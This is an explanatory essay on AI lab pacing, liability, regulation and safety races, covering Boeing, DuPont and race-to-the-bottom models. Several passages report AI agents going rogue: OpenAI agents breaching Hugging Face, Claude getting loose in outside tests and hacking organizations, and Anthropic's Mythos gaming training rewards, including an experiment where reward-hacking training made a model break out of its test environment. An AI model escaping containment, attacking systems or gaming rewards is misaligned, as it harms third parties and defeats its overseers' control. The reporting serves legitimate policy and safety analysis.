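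On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had broken California's computer crime law. The suit relies partly on a California law, in force since January 1, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The nonprofit claims that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards, Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports. It wants the court to prevent another such attack, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

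Without that California law, a lab could have gained legal protection by giving its agents more freedom and watching them less. The law removes this incentive, but it doesn't make a lab liable for everything its agents do, because plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case.

Amodei wants AI companies to pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. Mowshowitz, who quotes the proposal, agrees with Amodei that liability is needed but can't ensure safety alone. Under a rule like this, careful testing makes an accident less likely, and if one happens anyway, the lab can show that it was careful. But once the lab has done what a court would consider reasonable, the rule gives it no reason to wait longer. Courts also judge what is reasonable partly by what other companies do, so the standard can fall when the whole industry hurries.

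Concern for reputation can prevent some harms that the courts don't. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, other labs almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz likes Amodei's approach but worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. Reputational pressure also works only for practices that outsiders can see. For example, hardly any recruit could have known in June 2026 how well OpenAI monitored its test agents.

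### What hurrying cost Boeing

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how much a company can lose when it hurries to match a rival. Airbus began selling a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in December 2010. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 Airbus jets. A few weeks later Boeing decided to put new engines on the old 737 instead of designing a new plane.

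The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the plane. The United States did not let it fly again for 20 months.

In January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the grounding at $18.6 billion, including $8.3 billion in compensation to customers. It had just reported its first annual loss since 1997. A year later, in a settlement with federal prosecutors, it agreed to pay the victims' families $500 million, or about $1.4 million per victim, on top of what they obtained in civil cases.

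The House Transportation Committee's final report, released in September 2020, blamed faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's concealment of information and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration. It also found that competition with Airbus had put Boeing under tremendous financial pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule. For example, Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required it.

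If Boeing had given every customer that discount, on roughly 5,000 planes on order, the total would have been about $5 billion, a little over a quarter of what the grounding cost. The comparison is rough because simulator training alone might not have prevented the crashes, and because rushed planes that had no accidents don't become case studies.

Even here, lack of time was not the main problem. In 2012, five years before the first delivery, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the regulator. As with GPT-4o, the company went ahead despite the warning. A schedule with more slack makes it easier for managers to act on bad news, but they still have to be willing to do so.

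A frontier lab would probably lose less than Boeing did from a comparable mistake. Most of Boeing's losses arose because regulators grounded every MAX, and no regulator has comparable standing authority to halt the use of an AI model. But an AI lab's customers can move to a competitor within days, while airlines angry with Boeing had few alternatives because Airbus already had years of orders to fill.

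### What labs have done with extra time

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what a lab can do with extra time. Much of it concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks by trial and error and earns rewards for success. A badly designed task can teach the model to cheat. In February 2026, Anthropic threw away three days of Mythos's training after seeing signs that the model had learned to game its rewards.

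By spring Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It found problems in more than 10% of the task environments it was using and kept those out of use until it had fixed them.

An experiment suggests why this work was worthwhile. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models could cheat in. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. The same model before that training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved much better. All 80 environments were flawed, compared with perhaps a tenth of the normal mix, so the experiment exaggerates the danger Anthropic faced. But it shows that the flaws can cause the kind of behavior that embarrassed OpenAI.

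Some problems remained after the month. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about bad tasks, and the monitoring missed other bad tasks. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to its own incidents.

The security work took longer. Also in April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. But time spent on safety helps only with the dangers a lab works on, and this effort overlooked the tests run by outside companies, where Claude got loose.

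Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects as part of the pre-training delay it announced on November 30, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Amodei said the delay was not a response to any particular incident. The same day, the company said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and had set up restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

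This impressive number is not a good measure of what the delay achieved. EconoTimes does not say when Anthropic made the repairs. If it had made them all in November, it would have fixed about 600 a day, so the total may well include work from the spring. The count also doesn't separate trivial misconfigurations from holes through which someone could steal the model, and fixing just one such hole could justify the delay.

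### Do labs learn mainly by releasing?

The strongest objection to delay is that labs discover faults by releasing models, because hundreds of millions of people will try things that no tester thought of. If so, delaying a release by six weeks also delays these discoveries, and the lab makes the same mistakes later.

Testers can easily miss a rare fault that the public would encounter quickly. Suppose a fault appears once in a million conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the public has 10 million conversations a day, the fault appears about ten times on the first day. Testers would have to work for years to have the same chance of finding it.

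Labs now run agents through such long and numerous tests that they can find some of the worst faults without a public release, as long as the tests are properly contained and somebody reads the results. Automated tests and a trial with users both missed the problem with GPT-4o that the public found within days. But OpenAI's expert testers had also noticed it, so the release mostly added pressure to act. The Hugging Face attack is a clearer example, because it revealed very serious misbehavior in a model that no customer had ever used.

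A lab can also release a model in stages. If only 1% of the public's conversations use the new model, the rare fault appears about once every ten days. The lab learns of the fault later than it would after a full release, but the fault causes much less harm while the lab repairs it. If the repair takes a week from the first case, a full release will produce about 70 more cases, and the limited release will probably produce one or none. This makes staging worth the extra time when each case is serious.

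A lab can also release a model to a selected group first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Criminals could have used the model to find software flaws, so Anthropic first gave it to companies that could repair their own software. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Anthropic model, CyberScoop reported. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, according to Anthropic.

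Elsewhere, repairs have been slow. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after seven months, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck could find only 217 vulnerabilities fixed through the program, out of thousands reported. Anthropic's own count at the end of November was higher, but its 629 confirmed patches covered only about 12% of 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Delaying a general release gives defenders a useful head start only if they can make repairs quickly enough. A limited release can also leak. Within weeks, Anthropic was investigating a report that someone had gained unauthorized access to Mythos through one of the company's vendors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

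The group a lab chooses determines what it can learn. Banks and software companies will not discover how a chatbot treats a lonely 15-year-old. A few thousand volunteers might reveal this if the lab followed their conversations for months instead of just asking whether they liked the model. The GPT-4o trial failed because users' approval was the wrong thing to measure.

Deliberate misuse is easier to study in advance, because a lab can pay people to attack its safeguards instead of waiting for criminals to do it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic held back the general release of new frontier models after finding that its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models.

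## Does holding back win a lab more say over the rules?

Legislators notice when a lab holds back a model, and a selfish lab may hope to profit from that. In the invented example of a six-week delay, a company worth $1,000 billion gained $4 billion from more favorable rules. Restraint could produce such a gain by making the public less eager for a strict law, giving legislators a working practice to copy, or persuading them that the lab's advice is worth taking.

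### Heading off a stricter law

In the mid-1980s, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A survey then found that Americans trusted the chemical industry about as little as they trusted tobacco and nuclear power companies. The industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program of voluntary safety and environmental measures that every member had to join. The economist Thomas Lyon, who recounts this history in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation magazine, 2003), writes that one of the program's main aims was to keep the government from intervening too much.

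*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this strategy. Companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. The public then decides whether to campaign for a law. If it campaigns, the companies lobby too, and the contest determines how strict the law is. Companies can foresee this, so they voluntarily clean up just enough that a campaign isn't worth the public's time and money.

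The same reasoning applies to AI, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a campaign would produce a law requiring four weeks of testing before every major release. The first week is worth $8 billion to the public, the second $6 billion, the third $4 billion and the fourth $2 billion. The campaign costs the public $7 billion, and each week of testing costs the labs $3 billion.

| Weeks the labs test voluntarily | What the law would add for the public | Does the public campaign? | Labs' total cost |
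|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 billion | Yes | $12 billion |
| 1 | $12 billion | Yes | $12 billion |
| 2 | $6 billion | No | $6 billion |
| 3 | $2 billion | No | $9 billion |

The labs choose two weeks of testing, which costs them half of what they would pay under the law. The public also does slightly better. Two weeks of testing are worth $14 billion to it, while the law would be worth $20 billion but leave it with $13 billion after the campaign. The labs don't add a third week, even though it would be worth $4 billion to the public and cost only $3 billion.

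A scandal makes people easier to organize, which lowers the cost of campaigning. If that cost fell to $3 billion, two weeks of testing would no longer prevent a campaign, because the law would still be worth another $6 billion to the public. The labs would have to offer a third week of testing. In the model, then, labs hold back more when the public is closer to acting.

Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their toxic releases when the threat grew. But members of those groups were also customers and neighbors, so some companies may have been responding to them rather than to the threat of regulation.

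The argument is weaker for AI labs than for chemical companies because a lab can end a slowdown as soon as Congress loses interest, whereas a factory that installs cleaner equipment will usually keep using it. The public would be unwise to call off a campaign in return for a slowdown that is so easy to end. The example also treats the labs as a group, but a single lab that tested for two weeks while its rivals did no testing would bear the burden of testing alone and probably still be subject to the law.

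In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a strict law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). If such a ban would cost a lab $400 billion, making it one percentage point less likely would be worth $4 billion to that lab, but a rival that had not slowed down would get the same protection.

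*Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, a Conversation article republished by EconoTimes, suggested that labs might welcome a slowdown because it could delay the Sanders bill. That explanation fits the timing for Musk and Altman, who endorsed pacing that same month. It fits Anthropic less well, because Amodei had asked for binding regulation in June, before both the bill and the attack on Hugging Face.

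### How company policies became law

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments they would each publish one.

California made this a legal duty in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. The law requires companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

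The European Union arrived at similar rules in a different way. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice released in July 2025 lets them show that they comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, decide in advance which risks they will not accept, and keep the framework up to date. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

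In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed something similar nationwide. Their draft would require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). It would also override, or preempt, state laws for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In July the two introduced a version as the FRONTIER Act.

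Lyon's best example of legislators copying a company is DuPont, once the world's leading maker of CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production by 1999. After new evidence of damage in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999. By June 1990 governments had changed the treaty to require a complete phase-out by 2000, and many observers gave DuPont much of the credit. The company had shown that a stricter rule was affordable, and regulators could trust this more than lobbying. DuPont also had a large lead in making substitutes, so it benefited more than anyone from the new rule.

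A lab that already publishes a framework similarly shows that publishing one is practical, and the resulting law requires little extra work from it. SB 53 requires publishing a framework, which Anthropic was already doing. Anthropic can't take all the credit for the law, since legislators wrote it with advice from many people and had tried a stricter bill the year before.

A lab's influence on the template can also make its own policy worse. SB 53 lets each company write its own framework and penalizes companies that break their promises, so a company that promises less takes less legal risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, says Anthropic was the first lab to write a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy. He says the second document contains nothing binding about how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei defended the document as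 a way to keep some flexibility.

### Paying to be believed

Any lab can tell legislators that it cares about safety. The claim is more believable from a lab that has given up money for safety, as long as a lab that didn't care would not have made the same sacrifice.

Suppose legislators would write rules worth an extra $3 billion to a lab they trusted. A delay costs any lab $5 billion, but a sincere lab also values preventing harm to other people at $3 billion. The sincere lab therefore gains $1 billion by delaying, while a cynical one would lose $2 billion and so doesn't delay, which lets legislators tell the two apart. If the delay cost only $1 billion, both labs would delay, and legislators couldn't tell which was sincere.

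Amodei made a case of this kind in October 2026, in a reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular and supporting it was politically dangerous, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He said it had also delayed Mythos, refused to sell to companies based in China, put up strict filters against biological weapons, clashed with the Pentagon, and contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

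Calvin listed other things Anthropic had done. It had signed deals for $500 billion in computing and was spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. It had also written to Congress that the incidents in which Claude hacked real organizations were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, a letter it later walked back. Amodei replied that the computing deals and research were ordinary business from before his call for pacing. He took responsibility for the letter and said Anthropic could have handled it better. Mowshowitz accepted that the sacrifices on Amodei's list were expensive, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them, which would make those sacrifices poor evidence of its sincerity.

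A sacrifice also shows only that a lab cares, and a lab that cares can still give bad advice. Even legislators who trust Anthropic's motives have to judge whether its bill would work.

### What the labs asked for in 2026

Until June, Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency. It had supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all make labs disclose safety information. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that it had been too early to ask for more because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. He argued that the risks had now arrived and that governments should regulate powerful models as they do airplanes.

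Under his proposal, models trained with more than a certain amount of computing would have to be tested by outsiders for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, with protections against political favoritism. Either a public agency or private organizations authorized and inspected by the government would do the testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. It also correctly predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance.

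The same day, Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026).

Hassabis proposed a standards body, which could give labs a less visible influence over the rules. Whoever writes the technical tests largely decides what a safety law requires in practice, and many of the people who know how to write such tests work at the labs.

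On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. It was weaker than the June essay in several ways. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department, and labs could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. But Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves, with no standards or licenses. The bill also left out the government inspection that Amodei had wanted in June. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that auditors would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

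The draft also made it hard to stop a model. The danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which did little economic damage, would not by itself have shown that a model was this dangerous. The Commerce Department would also have had to persuade a federal court, which would not have had to defer to the department or the evaluators.

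Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim wrote that the draft arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law, although he also found good provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that Anthropic had gone from leading the debate on safety to being "on the defensive".

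Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within three days of the leak. Mowshowitz reprinted the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino wrote that federal policymakers had wanted to see what Anthropic's proposals might look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some ideas, such as pacing, because they were too new. He said the damage threshold came from California law. He argued that courts needed a meaningful standard because a power to halt models could be abused, but that the standard should not be so high that the government could never use the power. He promised to change the language on state laws.

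Mowshowitz was unconvinced. He thought the government needed to be able to take a model down first and argue about it later, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He also objected that as late as September, Anthropic had offered such a weak bill as a starting point. A company negotiating over regulation rarely ends up with stricter rules than it asked for.

By the end of November, Amodei was asking for much more. His five principles for legislation were risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. His program was still much milder than Sanders's, because labs could keep building more capable models and a ban would apply only to those that failed.

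Anthropic has clearly gained access in Congress. Offices there that work on AI wanted its ideas as a bill, which few companies of its age could expect. It has had less effect on federal law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside the company. Congress may be friendlier from January, when Democrats take control of both houses, but a bill could still get a cold response from the White House, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

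### When caution costs a lab influence

Anthropic lost federal customers because it refused to permit mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a category meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology. A lab excluded from military work can hardly influence military AI policy while its rival works with the Pentagon.

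The government also placed export controls on Anthropic. Mowshowitz describes the government's action against the model Fable 5 as an improvised version of the power to block first and argue later, and thinks it permanently damaged relations with American allies. This is weaker evidence than the Pentagon dispute that caution reduces a lab's influence, because officials might restrict any lab's model if it alarmed them. The Pentagon dispute, however, concerned limits on how customers use models, not the pace of development. Anthropic warned investors about political backlash in its prospectus.

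These conflicts seem to have changed what Anthropic asks for. Hashim reads the leaked draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after a capricious administration had targeted it. Mowshowitz wrote more sharply that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. If they are right, retaliation made the most safety-minded lab propose a weaker law. Anthropic had already lost influence with the administration, and its attempt to protect itself then hurt its credibility with some safety advocates.

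The value of a reputation for caution therefore depends on which government a lab is dealing with. It helped Anthropic with California's government in 2025 and hurt it with the federal government in 2026. A lab that slows down this year to gain influence is partly betting on who will be in power when Congress writes a law.

### Do the rules protect incumbents?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each established company but cost each consumer only a few dollars. The companies therefore organize, lobby and donate, while most consumers never hear about the rule. For example, Stigler noted that the board regulating American airlines had not let any new major carrier start up since the board's creation in 1938.

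In 1983 Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more. Innes and Sam (2008) list this among the reasons a company might voluntarily cut pollution, since cutting it can lead to stricter standards for everyone.

Suppose a safety law costs every AI company $20 million a year for audits, security staff and lawyers. A lab with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance. A start-up with $100 million in revenue spends 20%, which could easily put it out of business. If the large lab then wins half of the start-up's sales and half of that revenue is profit, it gains $25 million a year, more than the law costs it.

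An exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue would spare the start-up. The large lab would then pay its $20 million and gain nothing. But a company just over the threshold would still have to spend 4% of its revenue, so the exemption would only move the problem to medium-sized companies.

Sacks had been making this accusation against Anthropic long before his dare to the labs. In October 2025, while he was the White House's AI adviser, he said the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was to blame for state laws that were hurting start-ups. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a broader version of the argument in 2023. He compared people who sincerely fear AI to the Baptists who campaigned for Prohibition, and chief executives who want regulation to the bootleggers who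 profited from the ban, and he argued that the bootleggers usually win. Andreessen's firm invests in many AI start-ups, so he too has a financial interest in the rules.

The writer Cory Doctorow argues that regulatory capture comes from concentration, because five companies can agree on what to ask the government for and a hundred competing companies can't. This fits frontier AI well, since the small number of labs that makes a joint slowdown conceivable also makes joint lobbying easy. Doctorow wants governments to break up the dominant companies, not leave industries alone.

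Karpf argues that Amodei consistently asks for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making every lab adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. He is especially suspicious of embedded evaluators. If labs pay them as well as their own staff, the evaluators will depend on the companies they are supposed to check, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Banks have government supervisors working in their offices only because the law requires it. Karpf thinks evaluators without legal backing would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at Enron. He would prefer stronger enforcement by existing agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission.

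In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) similarly thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf and Noah want stricter regulation, while Sacks wants less. A legislator therefore could not use evidence of regulatory capture to decide which of them to follow.

People with the same worry reach opposite conclusions about state laws. American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* argued that start-ups can't afford to comply with many different state laws, while large technology companies have hundreds or thousands of lawyers. The Center for American Progress feared that blocking those laws would entrench the industry's power, and preferred a strong federal minimum that states could add to. A law that exempted small companies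 would address much of the concern about start-ups without entrenching the industry's power.

Stanton reports that Amodei agrees the public should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that strong "antibodies against corporate power" were healthy, and that a critic could find an ulterior motive for anything on his list of costly choices. That is true, which is a good reason to look at the details of what the labs propose.

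### Judging the labs by what they do

A lab that wants safer AI should be willing to go first. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators before any law required them, which counts in its favor. Its 14-day wait before using new models to help build their successors is less impressive, because Amodei had recommended a much longer one. Anthropic may have chosen the shorter wait because it sincerely feared losing to rivals, but a company that wanted credit for a rule without slowing down much would do the same.

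A company trying to keep out start-ups would want the rules to apply to them, but the labs' main proposals mostly exempt them. Amodei's June plan covers only models above a computing threshold, and SB 53 puts its main duties on companies with large revenues. However, the frontier labs' most important competitors are each other, and thresholds don't protect a large lab from a rule modeled on a rival's existing practice. Thresholds may not help Chinese developers either. The Conversation's article points out that expensive standards and limits on chip exports could stop companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba from catching up. Amodei openly supports export controls on national security grounds. They would also be good for Anthropic's business, so his support for them is little evidence of his motives.

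Liability is a harder test, because an industry that captures its regulator will often ask for protection from lawsuits, and Anthropic didn't. Cimino said the leaked draft preserved liability under state common law, and Amodei wrote in November that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from paying for harm. This partly meets Sacks's own demand that product liability discipline AI developers.

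Anthropic did much worse on letting states set stricter rules. The leaked draft would have replaced state laws that govern frontier AI, including SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, while sparing laws on subjects such as child safety. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, but Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model, so only Congress could have made the rules stricter later. Since Congress can take years to act, the draft would have protected Anthropic from tougher regulation during the period it considers most dangerous.

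Six weeks after the leak, Amodei took nearly the opposite position. He wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz quotes the passage with approval. California would have lost SB 53 under the leaked draft, but it could probably keep the law and add to it under the November principles.

The change is real, but it is hard to tell what caused it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had already promised to rewrite part of the draft after the criticism. Then Democrats, many of whom want stricter rules, won both houses of Congress. Amodei may have changed his mind, recognized a mistake, or adjusted to the new majority. Words like "mainly" and "most" also still allow a good deal of preemption. Because a bill is harder to write than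 an essay, the revised draft will show much more clearly what Anthropic is willing to accept.

### Why a selfish motive doesn't settle the question

DuPont profited from the rule it encouraged, and the rule still protected the ozone layer. Lyon thinks the environmental benefit was substantial and probably outweighed any loss of competition, but he doesn't think this always happens. When a company shows that a stricter standard is affordable, a regulator who weighs safety, profits and prices fairly will make a better decision, but a regulator who mainly wants to help a domestic company may adopt a standard that shuts out competitors and does little for anyone else.

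The same is true of AI rules. If a testing law would cost companies $2 billion and their customers another $1 billion in higher prices, but prevent $20 billion in expected harm, it is worth having even if Anthropic supports it only to hurt OpenAI. If it would prevent only $1 billion in harm, it is a bad law even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere. Well-meaning people can easily produce a bad law, as Amodei feared in 2023 and 2024.

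A lab's motives can still help readers decide which parts of its proposal to read most carefully. The lab and the public both want models secured against theft, but their interests differ more on when the government can stop a release. Under the leaked draft, courts would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but, as Calvin noticed, not the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use. Congress could correct that clause and keep the draft's security requirements, whatever Anthropic's reasons for writing either.

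## How does competition push labs to go fast?

A lab that takes time to secure its AI models against theft may finish behind rivals that don't. Researchers have built several models of how much safety a lab will give up to avoid falling behind.

### How rivals undercut each other

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed ability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). The team with the highest score, ability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The disaster is equally bad for every team, and the losers' precautions do nothing to prevent it.

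Suppose two teams have abilities somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and neither team knows its own. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, while losing or a disaster is worth 0. If both choose full safety, each has a 50% chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If Team A lowers its safety to 0.9, its AI has a 90% chance of being safe, but its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff of about 0.54. Team B's expected payoff falls to about 0.41, but Team B can raise it to 0.45 by also lowering its safety to 0.9. Team A then has a reason to lower its safety further.

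The teams stop cutting safety at 0.5, where the added danger from a further cut would outweigh the better chance of winning. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, half of what it would be if both had stayed fully safe, and the chance of a disaster is 50%. Neither team can do better by becoming safer alone.

### Ability, numbers and information

For teams that don't know their abilities, the final safety level is

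range of ability ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

up to a maximum of 1. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own ability, or everyone's. With an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of a disaster:

| Range of ability | Teams | Nobody knows any abilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
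|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0 to 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0 to 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

The danger is smaller when teams' abilities can differ more. A team gains one point by dropping every precaution. That point often decides the race when abilities range from 0 to 1, but much less often when they range from 0 to 4.

Extra teams usually increase the risk. A team's own precautions matter only if it wins, so a team with a one-in-five chance of winning has less to lose by skimping on them than a team with an even chance. But in some cases extra teams lower the risk slightly. If each team knows only its own ability, abilities range from 0 to 4, and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

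Knowledge about rivals is dangerous because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 points ahead has to cut its safety to 0.3, or the second team could overtake it by dropping all its precautions. With an enmity of 0.5, the second team would be less desperate to win, and the leader could keep its safety at 0.6.

This result depends on the best score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. Rivals who learn one another's abilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. The first effect is usually stronger, so the race is safer when abilities are public than when they are private, unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory. AI labs know only part of what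 their rivals can do, because they can test each other's released models but have to guess at the ones used internally.

Both models also assume that safety always slows a team down, though some safety work improves the product, such as stopping a chatbot from giving customers false information. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should therefore encourage labs to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. But it finds signs that companies neglect catastrophic risks, including reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers reward a lab for preventing faults they would notice, not for reducing the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

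### How long the race lasts, and how people play it

A lab also earns money during the race, which matters more when the race is long. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulated developers who copy whichever strategy earns the most. In the simulation, unsafe developers work faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings.

When the race is short and the final prize enormous, the outcome depends on the chance of a setback. Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If the chance of a setback is below about 33%, everyone is better off taking the risk. Above about 78%, safe development prevails. Between those thresholds, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off if all developed safely. In a very long race, income from each step outweighs the distant prize, and safe developers do much better. A lab that expects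 to build transformative AI next year therefore has more reason to skimp on safety than one that expects decades of ordinary business.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a similar game. A safe move took a player one step forward, while an unsafe move took them 1.5 steps and paid more at once. Unsafe moves also raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

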